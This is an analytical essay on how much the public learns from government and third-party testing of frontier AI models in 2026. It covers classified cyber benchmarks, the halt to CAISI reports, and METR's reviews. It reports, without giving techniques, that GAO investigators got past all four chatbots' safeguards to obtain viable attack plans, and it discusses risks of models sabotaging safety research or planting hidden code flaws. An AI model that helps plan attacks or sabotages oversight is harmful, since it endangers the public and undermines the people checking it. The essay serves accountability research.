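On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) states that the models "will be tested in classified environments". This goes further than the announcement, in which NIST wrote only that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". The agreements permit classified tests, but the announcement does not commit CAISI to running any, report that any have taken place, or give a rule for deciding which results the public will see.

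NIST wrote in the same announcement that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", including some of models that were still unreleased. Some accounts wrongly say that CAISI published that many.

In the sentence before, NIST describes evaluations made possible by CAISI's agreements with developers, so "such" may limit the 40 to those. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no agreements with CAISI, so on that strict reading the reports on their models are not among the 40. Of the reports described here, only the two from 2024 would count, and CAISI's predecessor wrote those. NIST may have used the word loosely, but even if all five reports count, they make up at most an eighth of the total.

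CAISI's job is to lead unclassified testing, so many of the other evaluations may be missing from the public record because of confidentiality terms, a shortage of staff to write them up or a decision not to publish, rather than because they are classified. A list giving the date, the model and the reason for withholding each result would distinguish these cases. The list could leave out models until they are released.

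Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation. NIST had already sent the announcement to its mailing list, so the wording survives. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models, and the removal doesn't show that the agreements had ended. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

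### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute has kept publishing results on American models, in three main forms. The first is the summary of trends. In December 2025 the institute reported on about two years of testing without naming individual models. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This comparison is a useful measure of progress that Anthropic's account of the same kind of testing lacks, but customers can't use it to choose between companies.

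The institute also reports on named models. In April 2026 it published its tests of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful American model. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and was the first model to complete it. The institute noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one. The institute published the task, the success rate and this major limitation, but no instructions for an attack.

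The third form is the developer's own safety report. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may find more. CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies did not mention. In 2025 Anthropic credited both institutes but did not say which flaws each had found.

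When findings are published in a company's card, the developer controls how they are presented, which was the basis of Simula's complaint about the British finding in the Mythos 5 card. A report from the institute itself avoids that problem, although the institute still relies on developers to supply the models.

### The Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports what happened when investigators posing as ordinary customers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. GAO did not ask the developers for special access. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study. The report is dated 16 October and was released on 18 November.

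GAO chose the four most-used platforms in April 2026. It tested each platform once, randomly giving two a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the investigators played people with limited knowledge of AI and started with written prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. Those prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised, using common ways of getting round safeguards. They had planned to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without success.

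None of the four lasted 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past them every time. They checked the plans through research, visits to the places involved and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. They found some factual errors and did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time.

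GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided. This is a lower standard than a successful attack, which also depends on the police and on luck. FedScoop's headline, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), is accurate under GAO's definition, but a reader who doesn't know the definition could easily take it to mean that the attacks would succeed.

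Four successes in four tests are strong evidence that determined amateurs can sometimes get this kind of help, but four tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the tests were a random sample of such attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 100%. For any one platform, with a single test, it would run from 2.5% to 100%, so GAO's results cannot show which company has the best safeguards.

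The study also does not measure uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but unlike Anthropic's biology trial, the tests had no comparison group working only with a search engine, so the time saved is a judgement.

GAO published a table of item-by-item results for platforms A to D without revealing which company each platform belonged to. It also withheld its techniques and redacted details of the plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO also removed information about the models to prevent misuse. GAO still released much more than the NNSA has released about Claude.

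Replacing the companies' names with letters protects the public less than the other redactions do. The public already knows which four platforms GAO tested and that all four failed, so an attacker would gain little from learning which letter stands for which company. But the letters hide some useful differences between the companies. For example, after the testing, one company suspended the investigators' account, while two others deleted parts of the chat history. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

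The published report includes the companies' replies, so readers can weigh their objections against GAO's findings. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). This is a fair point about how well the results describe current products, but GAO tested what people were using at the time. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. It also said it has separate policies for moderating paid American accounts, such as the one GAO's investigators had bought.

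OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, fewer than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still judged the resulting plan viable. OpenAI graded individual answers, while GAO looked at what a user could assemble from the whole conversation. A few bad answers may be enough to make a plan viable, and answers that are harmless on their own can add up to something dangerous.

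Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and OpenAI evidently had ChatGPT's responses to review. It is unclear whether Anthropic asked for the same material, received less of it, or could not find the conversation in its own records. GAO could resolve this by giving Anthropic the transcript in confidence.

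## The 2026 classified cyber benchmarks and the halt to public reports

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. Comparing what information the public received before and after these decisions is the closest thing available to an experiment on whether secret testing displaces public evidence. Cybersecurity suits this comparison because CAISI had already been publishing hacking scores. But the two decisions came within about a week of each other, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

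### What the order set up

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, until 1 August to create a testing process and a way for companies to take part.

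The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Because the threshold is secret, a company cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered. Under the order's voluntary framework, it can ask the government. If the model is covered, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The release to partners, such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, could come well before the public launch, although news reports often describe the 30 days as running up to the launch. The testers could therefore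 have their results early, keep them confidential until the launch and publish a summary that day.

Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A company can decline to take part, and the order does not let the government block a covered model.

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order neither requires nor forbids a public summary of the results. It doesn't mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. Nothing in it requires CAISI to stop testing models or publishing.

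Some of the secrecy predates the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal disclosed the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

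A pause tied to the order might have lasted less than two months, since the benchmark was due by 1 August. But the government has not released the instruction, so outsiders cannot check whether it had an end date or which reports it covered.

The reason for the instruction is also uncertain. The Journal linked it to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but that is not an official justification. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Concern about misuse is a better reason to withhold attack methods than to withhold scores, and CAISI's reports had consisted mostly of scores and comparisons.

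Rivalry inside the government is another possible explanation. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also reported a clash between the two men.

CAISI was already in a weak position after losing its new head in April. In May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* covered the Commerce Department's deletion of the page about its testing agreements. The deletion also came before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot be the only reason the government was telling the public less about CAISI's work.

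### Objections from Congress and outside critics

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

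The government could meet much of this request without publishing anything about American models. Budd argues mainly from competition with China, not from the public's need to check American companies' claims.

In the letter, Budd also interprets the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order is ambiguous on this point because the sentence about the director's "determination" follows one that covers both the threshold and the sharing of results. If Budd is right, the head of an intelligence agency controls what outside researchers learn from the tests.

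The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the director's other powers because the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes bringing in independent assessors.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticizes the order more broadly in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) for not requiring an unclassified summary for Congress or giving GAO a role. Even a developer's own staff may not learn how their model performed if they lack clearances. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records.

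GAO's lack of a role may matter less than it seems, because Congress can request an audit without the president's invitation. Examining a classified NSA process would still be much harder than testing four chatbots as ordinary customers.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. If that leaves CISA unable to contribute much, the NSA will have more influence over the tests than the order implies.

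### The case for secrecy

The best argument for classifying the benchmark, also from Hickok, is that an adversary who saw it could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. The tasks might also involve software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing them could help attackers directly.

Tests also lose their value when their questions appear in models' training data. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI. Scale's Max Fenkell said the questions had to be ones that models had never seen, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

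Both arguments justify keeping the tasks secret, but they are weak reasons to withhold the scores. DualChem itself shows that scores can be released without the tasks. Scale published its findings in October but withheld the 600 questions, which cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. The models also tended to answer even when they had recognised that a question was potentially dangerous.

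The government chose chemistry as the subject and its testing unit worked on the benchmark, but Scale announced the results. They reflected poorly on the safeguards of current models, and the public learned this without receiving a list of dangerous questions. The NSA could report on hacking in the same way.

The case for keeping the threshold secret is harder to judge. A developer who knew exactly where it was could train a model to stay just below it. But the order directs the agencies to share assessments with developers, who are best placed to do this. Customers and independent researchers, who couldn't exploit the threshold, aren't guaranteed to receive anything. Telling developers only whether a model is covered would reduce the problem, but the agencies could then tell the public the same thing once the model was on sale.

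The order also promises to protect companies' intellectual property and confidential information, and few would volunteer without that promise. As with CAISI's voluntary tests, this is a good reason to wait until the model launches before publishing findings, and to leave out technical details.

### The framework that stayed private

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified.

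The framework is supposed to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and to cover which partners get early access. Some details of how the government protects a model might help someone steal it, but the criteria for choosing partners, or a rule about when companies receive their results, seem much less likely to help an attacker.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met officials on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies that had not been invited were left uncertain, as were US allies, who did not know whether they could count as trusted partners. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations,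 called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The lack of detail was more awkward because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

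Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Unless a company volunteers the information, the public may not even learn that a test took place, which is the lowest of the five levels of disclosure. Google had volunteered something similar in July, when it announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. If nothing is announced about a model, it may have fallen below the threshold, its developer may never have submitted it, or it may be covered without anyone saying so.

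Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and sued on 1 September. The group had also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

The government quickly released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the pages beyond the involvement of Kratsios and another senior official. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But around the start of November, the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

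Redacted text may be unclassified, because the Act also lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and confidential business information. The official's remark in August suggests that the White House would have kept the framework private in any case.

### What CAISI has published since June

Several accounts suggest that CAISI stopped publishing altogether. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, states that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". Democratic Representative Ro Khanna made a similar complaint in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, but the same letter cites a CAISI evaluation from July (Khanna, 2026).

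NIST lists three assessments that CAISI carried out after the reported halt, one of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. They cover GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report is 21 pages long, covers capabilities, security and safeguards, and compares the model with earlier American and Chinese ones (CAISI, 2026).

The joint report on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, 44 days after the Journal's story. CAISI's three previous reports on Chinese models had appeared in September, December and May, so a six-week gap would have looked normal if nobody had leaked the instruction. The reports resumed before the August deadline. Officials may have lifted the pause early, made an exception for Chinese models or never meant it to cover them.

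NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking, the subject of the classified benchmark. It includes results from a test in which models receive a software flaw and must write a working exploit for it. Kimi K3 was also told to attack a simulated company network and succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best American or other closed models in earlier tests had succeeded in six and seven. NIST (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack.

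Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. But if it were as good as the model that succeeded seven times, a gap this large in that model's favour would occur only about once in 100 comparisons. The counts are therefore fairly strong evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the best model, but they don't show by how much.

Kimi K3 had an overall score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the assessment did not name the American models, so customers could not tell which of them were ahead. CAISI's 2025 reports had given separate hacking scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4, which customers could use to compare American products. With only an average, they could compare the American models as a group with a Chinese one, but not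 with each other.

The omission of model names is the clearest loss of detail between the two periods, but the reason for it is uncertain. The joint format could explain it, since the British institute also sometimes reports on unnamed models. American developers may have insisted on confidentiality, or officials may not have wanted to tell attackers which product was best. That last reason would be weak if the models were already on sale, because attackers could test them.

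| Public evidence | Before the halt | After the halt, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports mainly about American models | Two joint reports in late 2024 | No known CAISI report |
| Hacking scores for American models used as comparisons | Separate scores for named models in 2025 | An average for unnamed top models in July |
| CAISI reports on Chinese models | Three from September 2025 to May 2026 | At least three since July |
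| Results of the classified benchmark | The benchmark did not exist | No known results |

NIST has also started publishing and testing in other areas. On 27 July it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The results may help buyers and scientists, but they will not replace reports on hacking or on how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards.

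CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, has continued to publish guidance. It released practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of models. In November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift. ("SI" is the government's abbreviation for super intelligence.) CAISSI is inviting outside experts to find weaknesses in a method before testers rely on it, which nobody outside the government can do for the NSA's benchmark. But the draft contains no findings about particular models, so it does not make up for the missing results.

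### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's most drastic action against a model in June was to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which effectively took them off the market. This action did not depend on the new order. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to Forlini. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

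Neither account cites any published government evidence for this decision, and none appears to be public. It is unclear whether officials relied on a classified test, an unclassified one, a report from another company or a judgement based on Anthropic's findings. The classified benchmark was probably not the basis, because it was not due until August.

Anthropic's system card described some of the models' abilities and included a worrying result from the British institute, but outsiders could not learn from it what had persuaded the government to act. Without knowing the reasons, customers could not judge whether a similar product from another company was equally dangerous, and critics could not tell whether the government was treating Anthropic differently because of its dispute with the company over military contracts.

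Officials had good reason not to describe a weakness before it was fixed, but much less reason once Anthropic had strengthened the models and put them back on sale. The government could then have published an account like the one Anthropic gave in 2025 of the flaws that CAISI and its British counterpart had found.

The Freedom of Information case may still make some records public. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers most export controls, as a defendant.

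The episode also shows the limits of the order's promise not to create a licensing system. A company may be free to skip the voluntary review, but the government can still use a different law to stop it from selling a model. The public evidence therefore matters more than it would if officials could only offer advice.

### The Pentagon's argument about combining public data

On 30 July the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports by its independent weapons-testing office from public view. The Pentagon argued that foreign adversaries could use AI to derive classified intelligence from them, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports* (2026). Critics replied that the removal would make it harder for Congress and independent researchers to see how well weapons work, at a time when the office had also lost staff.

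The Pentagon's worry is reasonable in principle. Suppose three facts appear in separate reports: a radar works poorly in heavy rain, a class of ship depends on that radar, and the ship's backup sensor is years late. None of these facts is very sensitive alone, but an enemy who put them together would know when to attack. A person might need months to find such connections across 25 years of reports, but an AI model could look for them in an afternoon.

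This works because the reports contain specific facts about weapons that stay in service for decades. An aggregate score on a secret hacking test doesn't identify a target, a software flaw or a technique, so an adversary has little to combine with other information. A total out of 100 tasks can take only 101 values, while the item-by-item results could form about 10<sup>30</sup> patterns. Frontier models also go out of date within months.

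More detailed results would be riskier. If the NSA published separate scores for many types of software and dozens of models, someone with access to the same models could write imitation tasks and check whether the scores matched. Over time, they might learn roughly what the hidden tasks were like. Rounding the scores or reporting only a few broad categories would make this much harder.

An aggregate score can still help an attacker choose between models. But that risk comes from the score itself, not from AI's ability to combine public data, and it is small for models that anyone can buy and test.

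The government did not apply the Pentagon's reasoning consistently. CAISI published the hacking results for Kimi K3 a week before the Pentagon removed its reports, and NIST updated the assessment on 12 August instead of taking it down. The assessment also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as Khanna notes. Attackers would want that information, though it is also useful to defenders.

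Removing old reports also improves security less than never publishing them would have, because a serious adversary had 25 years to copy them. The removal may most affect researchers and contractors who relied on finding them online.

### How much classification explains

Classified results do not appear to have directly replaced CAISI's reports, because officials told CAISI to stop while the benchmark was still being designed. The plan for classified testing may have prompted the instruction, since officials tied the pause to the order. If so, they were deciding who should speak for the government before anyone knew what the tests would find.

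The pause also appears broader than the order, which deals only with hacking. The Journal described a halt to CAISI's reports on its model reviews in general. Those reviews also test whether models follow malicious instructions and whether Chinese models repeat political censorship. A classified cyber benchmark gives no reason to stop reporting on those subjects.

Security alone also makes it hard to explain which reports resumed. CAISI went back to publishing hacking results for Chinese models, although such results are supposed to be the most sensitive. The AI Action Plan's instruction on Chinese models could explain this, as could CAISI's duty of confidentiality to the American companies that cooperate with it.

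A staff shortage could explain some of the missing reports. By November, CAISI had lost employees, had no permanent leader and had an annual budget of $10 million, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let the administration alter or mute findings, while others thought it might bring the unit more money and influence. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

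The case is therefore some evidence that officials can use the start of a classified programme to justify publishing less. It is weaker evidence that classified testing itself requires them to do so. Even the first conclusion is tentative, because the account of the pause comes from unnamed sources and outsiders do not know which reports CAISI would otherwise have released. The measurable loss is also modest, because CAISI had published little about American models since 2024.

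The public has no results from the NSA's benchmark because they are classified. So far, this has not taken away anything people could read before, since the NSA was not publishing such scores. It would be more serious if developers began to cite the NSA's assessment in their system cards instead of publishing their own hacking scores. Readers could detect that by comparing the cards published before and after August 2026.

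## How outsiders can check findings that stay secret

A reviewer can read secret material and tell the public whether it supports the published conclusion. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know what the reviewer saw and who could have blocked the review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed recent examples come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities. In February and March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report.

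METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also draws on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where this nonpublic evidence affected its opinion. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for ones that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR published this and, after hearing more about the scans, downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Readers can therefore see that this judgement depends on Anthropic's word, although they cannot check the scans themselves.

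METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had redacted from the report, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic said it made four redactions to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

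The removed passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, which suggests that the public version contained most of the written evidence an expert would need. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should also have published its private answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in this conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

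### An error that only a reviewer could find

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified a false statement about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met that threshold. Anthropic had followed up with five employees whose first answers were less reassuring, but METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and suggested a corrected version.

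METR also saw the survey questions. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

A secret nuclear test of an AI model could have the same faults. An official might misreport one expert's answer, or the question might be too coarse to support the verdict. Someone who saw only the verdict could not detect either problem.

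METR published two versions of each review, one on the report as it stood and one on the changes Anthropic planned. In March, those changes resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends reading the first version, which shows what the company got wrong before outside review. In its post on the May review, METR (2026) promised another review if Anthropic's final wording materially affected METR's opinion.

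Anthropic decided what METR would review. The contents page of the public Risk Report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", and Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in that report. Readers therefore can't use METR's approval of the five earlier redactions to judge the missing appendix.

### Who could have stopped the reviews

Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its text before publication. METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and made no such changes in May. Anthropic let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions, without a general veto.

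Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the public report, which opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was "important to our conclusions".

METR explains the statement's limits in a footnote. Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

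A company could veto the earlier reviews, but people would have known about the veto. In the later study, companies had no veto over the report, but one could leave without anyone noticing. A reviewer could avoid both problems by naming the participants at the start and giving none of them a veto, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

A company's rules may also allow an outside check that no one requests. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but did not. The report did contain a review by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this review.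 A model can read far more of a company's files than a few visiting experts can, but in this case the company under review had made the model.

### What would change for classified material

METR's staff discussed Anthropic's evidence in a shared Slack channel and in comments on a draft. To review a classified red-team test of a model's nuclear knowledge, they would need security clearances, a need to know and a secured room. The Department of Energy would also have to clear their text. A company can give up its veto in a contract, but the department has to keep Restricted Data out of print. The department could still promise to decide by a deadline, to say how many passages it had removed, and to let the reviewers say whether any removal changed the meaning of their text.

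Reviewers of a nuclear test would also have to vouch for more than METR did. METR could reassure readers that the hidden passages hardly mattered, but in a nuclear test nearly all the evidence would be hidden. A reviewer would have to say that the secret results support the published verdict, and readers would have little else to go on. METR could compare Anthropic's claims with its own tests and with the public's experience of the model. Months of public use provide much less evidence about a model's nuclear knowledge, because few users try to build a bomb and even fewer could tell whether the advice was right.

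Expertise is another obstacle. METR wrote in its May review that it lacked the relevant expertise in fields such as nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. People who have both that expertise and a clearance are likely to have worked for the government or its laboratories, so it is hard to find a qualified reviewer who is a complete outsider.

### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check the classified cyber benchmarks that Executive Order 14409 had created. The Defense Department would choose assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government under long-term agreements. The federation named centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

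The Federation thinks this outside check would make the framework more credible, since the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. Suppose a fault makes a hacking task impossible to solve. Every model would fail it, and the NSA might conclude that the models were safer than they are. An assessor who tried the task independently could find the fault.

Under the proposal, cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. They could therefore overrule an assessor in secret. The public would benefit directly only if the assessor could publish something, such as a statement that it agreed with the NSA's decision or a count of its disagreements.

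The Federation accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because the order gives the government at most 30 days of early access. If the assessor worked after the NSA, one or both would have to hurry. If they worked at the same time, the assessor would be checking the benchmark and early results rather than the NSA's finished judgement.

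Whether such centres are independent enough depends on whose influence they need to resist. They do not depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. In discussing a different plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

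With a classified benchmark, though, the larger worry is government pressure. The proposed centres already work with the agencies they would be checking, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose among them. The department has also spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic. A centre that relies on the department for contracts might find it awkward to report that the NSA's threshold was badly designed, or that an Anthropic model was less dangerous than officials had said. The centres would probably be good at catching honest technical mistakes but less reliable when a sponsor wanted a particular answer.

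The proposal would add less to nuclear red-teaming, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are already federally funded research centres. The NNSA could ask a laboratory that took no part in a test to review it. Los Alamos and Livermore have long competed in weapons design, which gives each some reason to look for the other's mistakes, but the NNSA funds both. The agency would find it harder to ignore a review panel that also reported to Congress.

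### The Nth Country Experiment

The government has previously tested what people can learn about nuclear weapons from public sources. In spring 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a "credible nuclear weapon" without using classified information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. All three had clearances because anything they designed would be Restricted Data. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, describes how the project worked and how slowly its results came out.

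The physicists could communicate only in writing with the committee that oversaw the project, because the laboratory did not want committee members' facial expressions to reveal that the physicists were on the right track. Experts who grade an AI model's answers have a similar problem, because their reactions can confirm a secret.

The experiment ended in 1967 with the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. When two of the physicists later briefed officials, the laboratory's James Frank explained that the designers' success and their use of only public sources were unclassified, but any further detail was secret.

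Officials declassified a one-line verdict on a nuclear test in the 1960s, even though it was alarming. But the Archive obtained the project's summary report only in the 1990s. In January 2025, it published a second, heavily redacted report on the briefings.

The Department of Energy removed the bibliography from the summary report, although every source it listed was unclassified. A list of sources that successful designers had found useful would show readers which public claims to trust, just as official grades on a chatbot's answers would.

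The released pages also show that a verdict can leave out important context. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Without that detail, the task sounds easier than it was. The summary report also included a critique of the experiment by F. S. Eby and Lawrence S. Germain, a precedent for recording disagreement in a classified nuclear study.

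Late release can also expose mistakes in the redactions. The Archive has appealed the redactions in the second report because the department may have withheld information it had already released in the first. But a release after about 30 years would come too late to help anyone choosing an AI model.

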